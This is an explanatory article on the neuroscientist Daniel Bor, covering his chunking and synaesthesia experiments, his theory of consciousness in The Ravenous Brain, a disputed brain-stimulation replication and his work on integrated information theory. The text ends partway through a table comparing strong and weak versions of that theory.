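# Daniel Bor on consciousness and whether machines could be conscious

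## Bor's career and his experiments on chunking and synaesthesia

Daniel Bor is a British cognitive neuroscientist who studies consciousness, memory and intelligence, mostly by scanning people's brains while they do small mental tasks. His best-known work is *The Ravenous Brain* (2012), a book for general readers which argues that consciousness evolved to find patterns in information. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have toothache. Because Bor's theory describes consciousness by what it does with information, it raises the question of whether a machine that did the same things would have experiences. The theory draws on memory experiments that Bor began about a decade before the book.

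### Career and public writing

Bor finished a degree in psychology and philosophy at Balliol College, Oxford, in 1997, according to his profile at Capeia, and completed a Cambridge PhD in cognitive neuroscience in 2002. He did his doctorate at the Medical Research Council's Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit under John Duncan, who studies the brain basis of general intelligence, and Adrian Owen, who became known for looking for signs of awareness in patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. Bor co-authored early papers on both subjects. He stayed at the unit as a research fellow until early 2010 and then joined the consciousness science centre at the University of Sussex. He later took a career break for family reasons, as he explains on the website of the Cambridge Consciousness and Cognition Lab, and used it to write the book and give public talks. He returned to Cambridge on fellowships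 from the Daphne Jackson Trust, which helps researchers resume work after a break, and then from the Wellcome Trust.

In 2021 he moved to Queen Mary University of London (QMUL) as a senior lecturer in psychology. His staff page, QMUL's *Dr Daniel Bor*, describes two lines of current research. In his clinical work, he studies why some people keep their mental abilities in old age or dementia better than others, and whether new scanning methods could catch dementia earlier. He also applies information theory, the mathematics of how much you can learn about one thing from another, to recordings of brain activity.

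Bor has written for *New Scientist*, *Slate*, *Wired* and *Scientific American Mind*, and co-authored *30-Second Brain*, a collection of very short explanations of neuroscience. In 2012 he wrote a blog post about standards in his own field, "The dilemma of weak neuroimaging papers". A brain scan analysis runs a separate statistical test on each of many thousands of small volumes of brain. With 50,000 tests and a threshold of one in a thousand, chance alone would yield about 50 "active" spots, so researchers have to correct for the number of tests, and many had not. Bor discussed what to do about such papers after the psychologist Dorothy Bishop had criticised one of them in detail. Neurocritic, in *How Much of the Neuroimaging Literature Should We Discard?*, quotes his view that retracting them en masse was "almost certainly impractical". Bishop agreed that retraction was unrealistic and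 preferred to disregard the results. Russell Poldrack, another neuroimaging researcher, pointed out that most findings from before strict correction became common had since been replicated. Bor's own early results also come from that period, so it is useful to check whether they have been replicated.

### Chunking in the scanner

People use working memory to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. It can hold only a few items at once, but people can fit more into it by combining separate items into one meaningful unit, which psychologists call chunking. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Resolving the Electroencephalographic Correlates of Rapid Goal-Directed Chunking in the Frontal-Parietal Network*, give the example of the string "fbiibm". A reader who notices FBI followed by IBM has to hold only two items instead of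 six unrelated letters, and can easily recover the letters because both names are already in long-term memory.

The relevant brain regions form the prefrontal parietal network, which links parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex (the outer side of the frontal lobes) and the posterior parietal cortex (towards the top and back of the head) and is active in many demanding tasks. *The interaction between language and working memory*, a review of two decades of brain scanning, treats a frontoparietal network of this kind as the main one for working memory. The obvious explanation is that the network is more active whenever a task is harder. An experiment cannot test this just by adding items, because more items mean more to organise as well as more strain and more mistakes.

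Bor, Duncan, Wiseman and Owen found a way to separate the two, and published it in *Neuron* in 2003 as *Encoding Strategies Dissociate Prefrontal Activity from Working Memory Demand*. Volunteers lay in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. They watched a path unfold one location at a time on a four-by-four grid, remembered it over a delay, and then reproduced it. On structured trials, but not on unstructured ones, the locations formed a shape that a person could recognise as a unit, such as a letter.

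People remembered the structured paths better, but their lateral prefrontal cortex was more active on those trials, especially while they were memorising the path. Pang and colleagues, summarising the result, report the same increase in the inferior parietal lobule, part of the parietal cortex. On the unstructured trials, parietal and premotor regions were more active during the delay, when people had a longer list to remember.

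Prefrontal activity was lower on the trials where people made more errors, so it was not simply a measure of difficulty. Something that happens more on the easy trials must drive it, and the obvious candidate is spotting the pattern in the path and regrouping it as a chunk. A sceptic could still argue that the activity reflects effort, because finding a chunk may be hard even if remembering one is easy, and the extra activity came mostly at the stage when people would be looking for one. But most of Bor's point would still hold, because the effort would go into reorganising information, and memory load would no longer explain the activity.

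More than one experiment supports the finding. QMUL's *Publications* page for Bor includes a short 2001 paper whose title reports more prefrontal activation on an easier version of a spatial memory task. In *Prefrontal cortical involvement in verbal encoding strategies* (2004), Bor, Cumming and colleagues tested memory for spoken digits instead of locations. Volunteers heard a sequence of digits and repeated it. Some sequences had a mathematical structure, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and others were random. The structured ones were again easier to recall and produced more activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex during encoding, in both its upper (dorsolateral) and lower (ventrolateral) parts. So the effect does not depend on vision or spatial shapes.

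When people notice a numerical rule in a set of digits, they may be doing arithmetic, and that alone could explain the brain activity. Bor and Owen's next paper, published in *Cerebral Cortex* in 2007, compared mathematical recoding with mnemonic recoding, in which people group items using something they have already memorised. They concluded that a common prefrontal parietal network serves both. This makes arithmetic an unlikely explanation for the activity and recoding in general a better one.

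The role of the prefrontal part of the network is less certain. Pang and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 Chinese students as they joined character parts into new characters. Joining radicals, familiar components with their own meaning or sound, took 1.5 seconds and succeeded 99% of the time. Joining meaningless strokes took 3.3 seconds and succeeded 84% of the time. As in Bor's design, the easier condition involved more chunking, at least within the first 1.3 seconds, which the team analysed. Fast rhythms rose first over the back of the head, at around 350 to 420 milliseconds, and then over frontal areas, at around 400 to 500. Pang and colleagues suggest that posterior regions bind the parts while frontal regions check and reinforce the solution. The two time windows overlap and scalp recordings locate activity only roughly, so this interpretation is tentative.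 Still, Bor's scans, which are slow, are much better evidence that prefrontal activity rises with chunking than that the prefrontal cortex makes the chunks.

More recent modelling also gives a reason why a brain with limited storage would chunk information. In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, Soni and Frank (2025) built a neural network model of the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The model learned to store several items in the same population of prefrontal units, which let it hold more items but less precisely. This is a looser sense of chunking than Bor's, since a reader who groups six letters into FBI and IBM loses no information.

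Bor and his collaborators later studied chunking in patients with neurological disease. Their papers include a study of chunking in early Alzheimer's disease, a randomised trial of training in memory strategies for the same patients, and a 2017 paper whose title states that spatial structure "normalises" working memory performance in Parkinson's disease.

None of the scanning experiments measured consciousness. The volunteers were awake and aware of the sequences in both the structured and unstructured trials, so comparing the two isolates a kind of mental work, while experience stayed constant or at least went unmeasured. Bor made the further argument linking chunking to consciousness in *The Ravenous Brain*.

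### A savant with synaesthesia

In 2008 Bor, Jac Billington and the autism researcher Simon Baron-Cohen published a case study that connected Bor's work on chunking with his interest in synaesthesia, a condition in which one kind of input regularly brings an extra experience, such as a colour seen with a letter. Their subject was a man with Asperger syndrome, an exceptional memory for digits, and synaesthesia in which numbers brought colours and forms. The paper linked his memory to unusually high activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, the same region identified in the chunking studies.

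This fits the idea that he was exceptionally good at chunking because he experienced numbers in a form that was already easier to remember. But he was one person with three rare traits, so comparing him with ordinary volunteers cannot show which trait is associated with the brain activity, or whether the activity produced his memory or came from years of practice with numbers. To learn anything firmer about how synaesthesia arises, researchers would need to create it in people who did not have it.

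### Training adults to see coloured letters

Psychologists had already tried to train people to have synaesthesia. In the 1930s and 1940s, two of them drilled people in pairing sounds with colours, one using some 30,000 presentations, and got mixed results. Attempts resumed in the 2000s with letters and colours, but most training lasted well under an hour, according to the review *Synesthesia and learning*. Participants often came to behave like synaesthetes on certain tests, but reports of actually seeing colours were rare or absent.

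Bor and Nicolas Rothen led a much more intensive training study at Sussex, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2014 as *Adults Can Be Trained to Acquire Synesthetic Experiences*. Fourteen adults without synaesthesia trained for nine weeks on pairings between 13 letters and 13 colours, with the other 13 letters left untrained for comparison. Fradera (2014) describes a half-hour session each workday, plus homework. There were 13 tasks, many of which got harder as the participant improved. In one, a letter appeared on a touchscreen and the participant had to touch its paired colour as fast as possible.

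The team then gave participants two diagnostic tests for synaesthesia. In the consistency test, a person picks a colour for every letter several times, in random order, and the score is the average distance between the picks. Synaesthetes choose nearly the same shade each time. In the synaesthetic version of the Stroop test, letters appear in colours that match or clash with the person's associations, and slower answers to the clashing letters show that the association is involuntary. After training, the participants passed both tests for the letters they had trained on.

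In *Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia*, Schwartzman, Bor and colleagues (2019) report that 12 of the 14 participants also described something like synaesthesia. One glanced at the university's sign on the way into campus and saw its letters in colour. Another felt that the inside of their head was pink on seeing a "p". For some, letters took on personalities, with "x" boring and "w" calm, according to the university's own announcement, *Training can lead to synaesthetic experiences, study shows* (Bealing, 2014). When the team retested participants three months after training, the colours had largely gone. Rothen told Bealing that the team was not claiming to have turned anyone into a genuine synaesthete.

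A rise in IQ drew the most attention outside the field. The trained group gained an average of 12 points, while a control group that took the tests without any training did not improve. The test was the Cattell Culture Fair, which has a standard deviation of 24 points instead of the 15 used by most IQ tests, so the gain is about 7.5 points on the familiar scale. After nine weeks of memory exercises, the trained group may well have also tried harder the second time. In a press report reposted on the Art of Memory forum, Bor acknowledged that the gain might be a general benefit of memory training, but he suspected that synaesthesia had something to do with it because such large jumps are so rare. The study had 14 people and no control group doing comparable exercises, so it cannot separate these explanations.

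### Could association or suggestion explain the reports?

The diagnostic tests are much weaker evidence of synaesthesia in people who have been trained. The consistency test works on the general population because someone without synaesthesia has to remember a string of arbitrary choices, and usually fails. Someone who has practised "p is pink" for nine weeks can pass from memory without experiencing any colour. The remaining evidence is the participants' own reports, but people who have spent weeks on letters and colours in a consciousness laboratory may guess what the researchers hope to hear, or may have the experience because they expect it.

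Hypnosis research shows that the second possibility is real. Schwartzman and colleagues describe an experiment in which four highly suggestible people were given a hypnotic suggestion that digits had colours. Without weeks of training, they then missed black digits on a background that matched the digit's suggested colour, as synaesthetes tend to, and described what they saw in similar ways.

The Sussex team's second study, *Coordinated neural, behavioral, and phenomenological changes in perceptual plasticity* (2018), partly addressed the objection. Rothen, Schwartzman and colleagues trained 18 people for an hour a day over five weeks to associate letters with colours. They never used the word synaesthesia and told participants that the study was about short-term memory. Ten others took the tests twice with no training. A further 17 did equivalent training in which each letter was paired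 with an abstract symbol instead of a colour.

| Group | Reported experience | Interference from the associations | Excitability of the visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and colours (18 people) | Colours, in all 18 | Increased | Increased |
| Letters and symbols (17 people) | Seen symbols, in 3 of 17 | Increased by a similar amount | No change |
| No training (10 people) | No interview results given | No change | No change |

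The symbol group formed associations as automatic as those of the colour group and had the same kind of interview, yet few of its members reported seeing anything. Automatic association alone therefore does not produce such reports. Rothen and colleagues also looked for changes that participants could hardly fake. They applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex to make people see brief flashes called phosphenes, and found that weaker pulses were enough after colour training. The brain's electrical response to plain checkerboard patterns, which were not part of the training, also grew. Both changes were about as large as the differences that earlier studies had found between natural synaesthetes and other people.

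The evidence still has gaps. The magnetic result comes from the nine people in the colour group with complete measurements, and the checkerboard effect appeared in one of three components of the brain response. The team ran the three experiments one after another and did not assign people to groups at random. Rothen and colleagues concede that training may just have made people better at discriminating colours, and that this alone might explain the changes in the visual cortex. The interviewer asked participants to describe "any associated color" experience they had when looking at the letters, which is quite a strong hint, and colours are surely easier to imagine on request than abstract symbols. After the study, 15 of the 18 said they had not known its real aim. This is evidence against deliberate compliance, but weaker evidence against imagination, since a person can picture a colour vividly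 without guessing why they were asked.

Schwartzman and colleagues re-examined the interviews and found that the trained colours lacked what they call perceptual presence, the quality of seeming to belong to the world. Every participant described both a black letter and a colour that went with it, and nobody confused the two. Natural synaesthetes usually say the same, whereas in another hypnosis experiment the suggested colour replaced the real one. This is decent evidence that training and hypnotic suggestion produce different states, but it doesn't distinguish synaesthesia from mental imagery, which also lacks presence. Researchers still disagree about whether natural synaesthesia is itself a form of vivid imagery. The team's full comparison appeared in *Collabra Psychology* in 2023, with a title that refers to "extensive phenomenological overlap" between trained and natural synaesthesia.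 It also relies on what people say about their experiences, so it has the same difficulty distinguishing synaesthesia from imagery.

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From multisensory integration to synaesthesia*, propose a stricter standard. To count as acquired synaesthesia, a trained association must be consistent, automatic, vivid, lasting and able to interfere with behaviour, and studies should control for attention and memory strategies. The Sussex training does well on consistency and interference, and arguably on vividness. It fails on durability, at least on the 2014 evidence, because most of the colours had faded within three months.

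## The theory of The Ravenous Brain and how it has fared

In *The Ravenous Brain*, Bor (2012) based an evolutionary argument on the findings about chunking. He proposed that consciousness evolved as a fast way to gather knowledge, and that its main use is to come up with new ideas when old habits fail.

### The argument of the book

Bor starts from the idea that an animal does better if it learns how its surroundings work. In the University of Sussex's *Sussex neuroscientist explains why we're hungry for puzzles* (2012), he compares conscious thought to evolution, because both can produce an innovation that gets an animal out of danger. Evolution needs many generations, but a thinking animal may need only a few minutes.

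Most behaviour doesn't need innovation, and unconscious processing handles it well. Bor restated his theory in *That last Sudoku number* (Capeia, 2018). In an experiment he describes there, professional golfers putted better when they also had to listen for beeps, while novices putted better when they concentrated on their technique. So awareness can interfere with a skill you have already learned, but you seem to need it while learning. Bor adds that people need consciousness for logic, most kinds of sequence and all but trivial mathematics.

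Awareness holds very little at once. If two versions of a café photograph alternate with a blank screen between them, viewers take about ten seconds on average to notice that a prominent railing has moved. The few things people do hold in mind are whole objects, such as a person or a car, rather than patches of colour. Chunking gets round the limit by packing more into each item, and can also reveal how something works. Bor's example is the sequence 21, 32, 43, 54. The rule "add 11" takes up less room than four separate numbers and also gives the next one.

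Bor concludes that consciousness serves to find structure and to innovate. He thinks this explains why people enjoy sudoku even though it brings them neither food nor a mate. Sanders's *BOOK REVIEW* quotes his phrase for this drive, a "chronic mental hunger".

The premises are plausible, but they don't establish the conclusion. They show that people are conscious while they do this kind of work. Attention and working memory might have evolved to do the work, and experience might accompany them for some other reason.

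### What the argument supports

Bor's argument gives some indirect support to his claim about what consciousness is for. Which brain network supports consciousness is a separate question that needs evidence from brain scans, damage and stimulation. Bor could be right about the purpose but wrong about the network if, for example, experience depends on the back of the brain and the prefrontal cortex only uses what is experienced.

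Bor's argument does not help explain why there is experience at all. Evolution selects for what is useful, and his premises do not rule out a creature that finds patterns just as well without feeling anything. In the Capeia essay, he calls the privacy of experience an "accidental design constraint" that exists only because our brains are not wired together. He cites Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins who share part of a brain structure called the thalamus. One twin seems to sense when the other is thirsty. This is decent evidence that experience need not be private, but it does not explain why anyone feels anything.

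### The 2012 paper with Anil Seth

Bor made the scientific case with Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex, in *Consciousness and the prefrontal parietal network* (2012). They noted that researchers kept finding the prefrontal parietal network in studies of consciousness but rarely asked what it does psychologically. They proposed that attention selects what enters consciousness, working memory holds at least some of those contents, and chunking then searches them for useful patterns.

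Much of the paper defends the link between attention and consciousness against researchers who consider them separate processes. These researchers had argued, for instance, that people can take in the gist of a scene without attending to it. Bor and Seth cite an experiment in which people tracked several moving objects while a natural scene appeared. At first, 88% of them failed to notice the scene, compared with 4% of those who had only the scene to deal with.

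Bor and Seth base their case for chunking on Bor's own scans. His 2007 study with Adrian Owen found more activity in the network when people recoded digits than when they did mental arithmetic or retrieved long-term memories, even though those tasks were at least as hard. Bor and Seth infer that if the network supports consciousness and chunking activates it most strongly, chunking may be central to consciousness. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they acknowledge that the network responds to almost any demanding or novel task, so chunking and consciousness could both involve it without being closely related. They also treat working memory as conscious "by definition", which assumes part of the link they want to establish.

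Their account has testable consequences. Nobody should consciously perceive anything without at least some attention, people should need consciousness to process a new series of items, and activity in the network should fall as people lose consciousness. For the last of these, they cite a study in which lateral prefrontal activity declined as volunteers received more of the anaesthetic propofol.

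Bor and Seth also write that it would count against their view if paying more attention to a feature made people less likely to report seeing it. An earlier experiment came close to this result when it found that making an image more visible lengthened its afterimage, while paying more attention to the image shortened the afterimage. They reply that attention might suppress afterimages because they are useless. That may be so, but if attention can either strengthen or suppress an experience, it is hard to say what result would show that attention and consciousness are separate processes.

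Bor and Seth also acknowledge that some studies had found activity in the network during subliminal processing, and that one suggested the activity mostly follows a change in perception instead of causing it. Their claims about chunking are tentative throughout. In *Attention and Consciousness in Different Senses*, the collection that includes their paper, Tsuchiya and Van Boxtel (2013) contrast the paper with a contribution by Catherine Tallon-Baudry. She objects that many experiments had not varied attention and consciousness independently, so activity that researchers attributed to one could be due to the other.

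### Effortless experience and unconscious learning

The theory fits the experience of solving a crossword better than that of lying in a warm bath. Someone in the bath experiences plenty without solving anything, and a toothache doesn't seem to involve chunking either.

Bor has a partial answer for perception. He argues that when we look at a chair, we see a chair and not a collection of parts, so even idle looking involves structured information. But he also says the brain does the enormous work of assembling such objects without our noticing. If so, unconscious processing has already done the chunking by the time we see the chair.

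A better defence is that something can have a function without performing it all the time. The immune system's function is to fight infection, even when you are healthy. Effortless experience is therefore compatible with Bor's evolutionary claim, but it counts heavily against the stronger idea that chunking is what makes a state conscious. Bor's own advice on meditation also counts heavily against that idea. According to the University of Sussex, he recommends meditation as a rest from our accumulated chunks, which lets us see "how beautiful much of the world really is". If experience stays vivid, or becomes more vivid, when we chunk less, it can hardly consist of chunking.

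Unconscious learning is also a problem for the theory, because people pick up patterns without looking for them. Pang and colleagues distinguish the fast, deliberate chunking that Bor studied from the slow kind that builds up through long practice, as in chess or sequences of movements. The slow kind depends critically on the basal ganglia. Soni and Frank's model learned to chunk by reinforcement, keeping the strategies that earned rewards. Prefrontal activity does not guarantee awareness either. *Unconscious high-level information processing* (2012), a review of the evidence, concludes that stimuli people are not aware of can also activate the prefrontal cortex.

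Bor and Seth knew of some such cases, including one in which "stop" signals that people could not see still affected their responses. They replied that none involved working through a new series of items. They also doubted a well-known claim that people choose better between cars, each described by 12 facts, if they weigh the facts unconsciously. Later experiments found no such advantage, or that conscious thought did better.

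The narrower claim that consciousness may help people find a pattern quickly and deliberately in unfamiliar material survives. That is a reasonable function for consciousness, but it means that finding patterns is not unique to it.

### The front of the cortex or the back?

Much of the evidence for the prefrontal parietal network comes from people reporting what they see. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture, and experience flips between the two although neither picture changes. Brain scans show activity in the network when experience flips. But people in these studies usually press a button at each flip, and the network might be active because they are noticing the change and deciding to respond.

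*Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex* (Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2017) describes two attempts to remove this problem. In one, researchers inferred the flips from reflexive eye movements instead of asking for reports, and activity in the network fell greatly, especially in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. In the other, researchers made the flips impossible for participants to notice and detected no change in the network. The second result is harder to interpret because it is debatable whether a flip that nobody notices is a change in experience.

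In *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front*, Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) cite Bor and Seth among those who consider the frontoparietal network essential to consciousness, but argue that the neural correlates are at the back of the cortex. Some of their best evidence comes from old surgical cases. One man, known as Patient A, lost most of both frontal lobes. He then toured a neurological institute with a group that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual. Another patient's IQ rose after surgeons removed nearly all of his prefrontal cortex.

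Damage further back has more specific effects on experience, such as leaving people unable to recognise faces or distinguish colours. Electrical stimulation there produces flashes, sensations of touch or apparent motion much more reliably than stimulation of the front. Researchers could also use activity at the back of the cortex, but not the front, to predict whether a dream contained faces, places or speech.

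Boly and colleagues also question inferences like the one Bor and Seth drew from chunking. They used Neurosynth, a database of thousands of brain imaging studies, to ask what a study is likely to be about if a given region is active. Activity in the frontal spot most consistently active in studies of consciousness best predicted the terms "phonological" and "task", as one would expect if the region helps people carry out instructions.

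This is a strong case against the view that people need an intact prefrontal cortex to be conscious at all. The evidence from damage to the back of the cortex is less direct. Large lesions on both sides of the posterior cortex are extremely rare, so Boly and colleagues rely partly on damage to the fibres that connect its two halves. Such damage was present in 98% of patients who were still in a vegetative state a year after a head injury, but an injury that tears those fibres may well do a lot of other harm.

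Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau defended the role of the prefrontal cortex in a companion article, "Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?" They argued that studies have failed to find prefrontal involvement largely because their methods have limited sensitivity, and that prefrontal damage does affect subjective perception. Bor and Seth had cited evidence of this kind, including a study in which patients with prefrontal damage on one side identified briefly flashed numbers correctly but were less likely than healthy people to say they had seen them. Boly and colleagues accept the finding but note that the damage only raised the threshold for seeing, so they treat the region as an influence on experience and not part of its basis. Bor and Seth add that the undamaged side can quickly take over, which would hide the region's importance, though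 this does little to explain the cases of patients who lost most of both sides.

Boly and colleagues count the parietal cortex as part of the back of the brain, so even if they are right, the parietal half of Bor's prefrontal parietal network could belong to the basis of experience. The prefrontal half, where his early chunking studies found their main effect, is in doubt. The prefrontal cortex might still influence what people become aware of. Liu, Bayle and colleagues (2023), in *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting*, link frontoparietal networks to conscious report through attention, which is close to the role Bor and Seth gave them.

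### Testing the network with magnetic stimulation

Scans show only that activity and awareness go together. To find out whether the prefrontal cortex contributes to awareness, researchers can disrupt it and see what changes. Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues did this in 2010, using rapid magnetic pulses that are thought to dampen a patch of cortex for up to 20 minutes. They reported that after stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, people could tell two shapes apart as well as before but were worse at judging how clearly they had seen them.

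This is a loss of metacognition, a person's ability to judge whether their own perception or decision was correct. Many researchers use metacognition as an index of awareness, because a person who sees something only unconsciously might answer correctly while believing they are guessing. The index is imperfect, since someone could have a vivid experience and still judge their own accuracy poorly.

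Bor, Seth and two colleagues tried to repeat the result. In their first experiment, a square and a diamond flashed for 33 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that made them hard to see. Participants said which shape was on which side and whether they had any confidence in the answer. The program adjusted the contrast so that everyone answered about 75% of trials correctly. Each person did 300 trials before the stimulation and 300 after it.

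The team assigned 90 people to five groups. One group received stimulation to the prefrontal cortex on both sides, one to the parietal cortex on both sides, one to both regions on the left, and one to both regions on the right. The control group received stimulation at the top of the head. Rounis and colleagues had used sham stimulation as their control, which participants could easily distinguish from real stimulation because prefrontal pulses often make the face twitch.

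The main score compares two quantities. The first, d′, measures how well a person tells the shapes apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The second, meta-d′, is the d′ one would infer from the person's confidence ratings. If meta-d′ minus d′ is zero, the person's confidence reflects all the information behind their choices, and if it is negative, some of that information is lost.

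| Experiment | People tested | People analysed | Change in score with prefrontal stimulation | Estimated chance of detecting a real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounis and colleagues | 20 | 20 | −0.4, compared with sham | 31% |
| Bor and colleagues, first | 90 | 53 | +0.06, compared with top of head | 41% |
| Bor and colleagues, second | 27 | 17 | +0.07, after compared with before | 31% |

None of the stimulated groups in the first experiment differed reliably from the control group. In the second, everyone received prefrontal stimulation, and those whose score changed by at least 0.4 in either direction came back for a control session. Of the seven who qualified, three had got worse and four had got better. Six of the seven also changed markedly after the control stimulation. No one who got worse after prefrontal stimulation stayed stable after the control.

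That second design was meant to catch even one person who showed the effect. But if six out of seven people change markedly after control stimulation, individual scores are very noisy, and the noise could easily hide a small real effect. The average across participants is more informative, and it shows no sign of a loss.

### The argument over excluded participants

The dispute that followed was mostly about which participants to exclude. Bor and colleagues dropped anyone with a hit rate or false-alarm rate below 5% or above 95%, because z becomes unstable near the extremes. Raising a hit rate from 50% to 54% changes z by 0.1, but raising it from 95% to 99% changes it by about 0.7, so a few answers can change a person's score considerably. The same rule would have removed 13 of the 20 people in the study by Rounis and colleagues.

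When Bor and colleagues put the excluded participants back into their first experiment, they did find a significant difference between the prefrontal and control groups (p = 0.037 on a one-tailed test). They had included this analysis as a warning about bad data. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters, defending the original study in 2018, took the result as a successful replication.

As Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) summarise the criticism in *Response to Ruby et al*, Ruby and colleagues ran simulations in which excluding people made no difference to the rate of false positives, and concluded that the exclusions had needlessly reduced the chance of finding a real effect. Bor and colleagues answer that a score that no longer measures metacognition should be left out of the analysis, whatever that does to the error rate. They also point out that the disputed difference came more from an improvement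 in the control group than from a loss in the prefrontal group. The difference disappeared when they used a test suited to the skewed data (p = 0.19), or either of two other ways of calculating meta-d′.

Bor and colleagues have the stronger case here. A result that depends on the least reliable scores and on one way of calculating them is a weak replication. But by Ruby and colleagues' own estimates, in the last column of the table, even the best of the three experiments would miss a real effect more often than not, which is a problem for both sides. Bor and colleagues admit that all three were underpowered, and that stimulation at safe levels may be too weak to matter. So the study removes a piece of evidence for the prefrontal cortex's role without providing much evidence against it.

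Later work has not settled the question. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022) planned a test with 62 participants, *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, but withdrew it after the pandemic and the end of their funding left them with 20. Another team used a scan of each person's brain to aim the pulses, as Bor and colleagues had recommended, and reported a positive result in *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported by function of the lateral prefrontal cortex*. A causal role in judging faces would support the original idea, though it would concern how people assess their perception, not whether they have an experience.

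Bor's position seems to have changed less than one might expect. In 2017 he and his colleagues wrote that their results were consistent with the new doubts about the prefrontal cortex. In their 2018 response they stressed that they had never denied the prefrontal cortex a role. In his Capeia essay, published eleven months after the stimulation study, Bor presents the link between consciousness and the whole network as the field's main finding and doesn't mention the null result.

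### How reviewers received the book

Reviewers mostly liked *The Ravenous Brain*. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found its evolutionary argument compelling. The bookseller Powell's quotes praise from *Nature* and *New Scientist*, though booksellers tend to select positive remarks. The Times Higher Education reviewer compared Bor to "a good young wine" and hoped that laboratories would test his claims about chunking so they could escape "the popular science box".

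The stimulation study examined the network but did not test the link between chunking and awareness. A more direct test might check whether people become aware of faint material sooner when it contains a pattern they can chunk. The theory has had some influence on research into expertise. The 2013 study *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess* draws on Bor's conception of consciousness.

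The book's most contentious claim may be about mental illness. According to the University of Sussex, Bor describes attention-deficit disorder, schizophrenia and autism as "disorders of consciousness", a term doctors normally use for conditions such as coma and the vegetative state. He also writes about his father's stroke and his wife's struggles with a form of bipolar disorder. He suggests that disrupted sleep is a cause of some psychiatric conditions, not just a symptom, and that treatment could focus more on sleep.

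The suggestion about sleep is useful because doctors can test it by treating the sleep problem and seeing whether the illness improves, but it would be just as plausible without any theory of consciousness. The broader label is harder to defend. Almost any mental illness alters experience, so calling one a disorder of consciousness explains little unless the theory also specifies what has gone wrong. If the problem is supposed to be poor chunking, autism fits poorly, since the man with Asperger syndrome whom Bor studied in 2008 had an exceptional memory for digits.

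## Bor on rival theories and the measurement of integrated information

Two other theories of consciousness have attracted far more research than Bor's own. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is identical to a system's integrated cause-effect structure, and a number called phi measures its amount. Bor's (2013) cover story for *New Scientist*, *This is your brain on consciousness*, described both theories for general readers and argued that neuroscience is a better way to understand the mind than philosophy. His detailed work on integrated information has appeared in co-authored papers, so the positions in them may not match his own view on every point.

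### The workspace and the chunking theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the workspace model. According to Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Emerge from a Data Broadcast*, he took the idea from early artificial intelligence, in which specialised programs shared information through a common store called a blackboard. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) describes the workspace as a hub that binds signals together and passes them on. Your hearing system may process a sound without your noticing it, but once the sound reaches the workspace, you can remember it, describe it or act on it.

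Bor's theory is compatible with the workspace theory, since the working memory at its centre is much like a workspace with limited capacity. But the workspace theory holds that broadcasting makes information conscious, whatever the brain then does with it, while Bor's main claim is about what conscious information is for. The workspace theory accounts better for the experience of someone lying idly in a warm bath, because the brain can broadcast a feeling of warmth without looking for any pattern in it.

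### What integrated information theory implies

Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory requires a system to be physically integrated, not merely to function in an integrated way. Tononi and his colleagues start from features they take every experience to have. For example, each is a single whole, and each is specific, so it rules out countless others. They then work out what a physical system must be like to have those features. It must carry information as a whole that its parts do not carry separately, and must do so to a greater degree than any overlapping system. The second condition would explain why you have one mind instead of a separate one for every overlapping group of neurons.

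The theory applies to all matter, and in *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), including Bor, accept that it implies a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists essentially everywhere. On their reading, the theory divides space into conscious patches with no gaps between them, nearly all with only a trace of experience. They don't consider this a serious problem, because every other explanation of how matter produces experience also seems implausible. For readers who dislike the label, they suggest calling the traces "proto-consciousness", though this is mostly a change of wording.

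Barrett and colleagues also reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out in 2014 that a grid of inactive logic gates can have as high a phi as you like if it is big enough. That seems to give an idle grid an enormous amount of consciousness. They answer that a high phi does not mean a rich experience. According to the theory, the grid would experience only empty space, with no sense of time, and this would never change. The reply makes the result less absurd, but the grid still has an experience, which they concede is counterintuitive.

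### Why Bor and his colleagues split the theory

Their main criticism is mathematical. The theory's official formula requires the probability of each possible next state given only the present state. A brain's next state also depends on its earlier states, so the formula has no unique answer for a brain. It also requires searching every possible way of dividing the system in space and time. Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has computed the result for any real physical system.

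Researchers have measured proxies instead. Barrett and colleagues stress that a proxy is different from an approximation. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's because physicists can calculate the size of the error. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living because no formula connects the two.

The most successful proxy is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and measure how varied the electrical response is. In awake people the response spreads widely and differs from place to place, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local and uniform. Doctors have used the index to assess patients with brain injuries. The result is impressive but is weak evidence for the full theory, because the index ignores several of the theory's requirements and workspace theorists can arguably explain the same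 findings.

*The strength of weak integrated information theory*, by Mediano, Rosas, Bor and colleagues (2022), proposed separating two versions of the theory. Bor's co-author Adam Barrett had already argued for a weak version in a conference talk (Barrett, 2019).

| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
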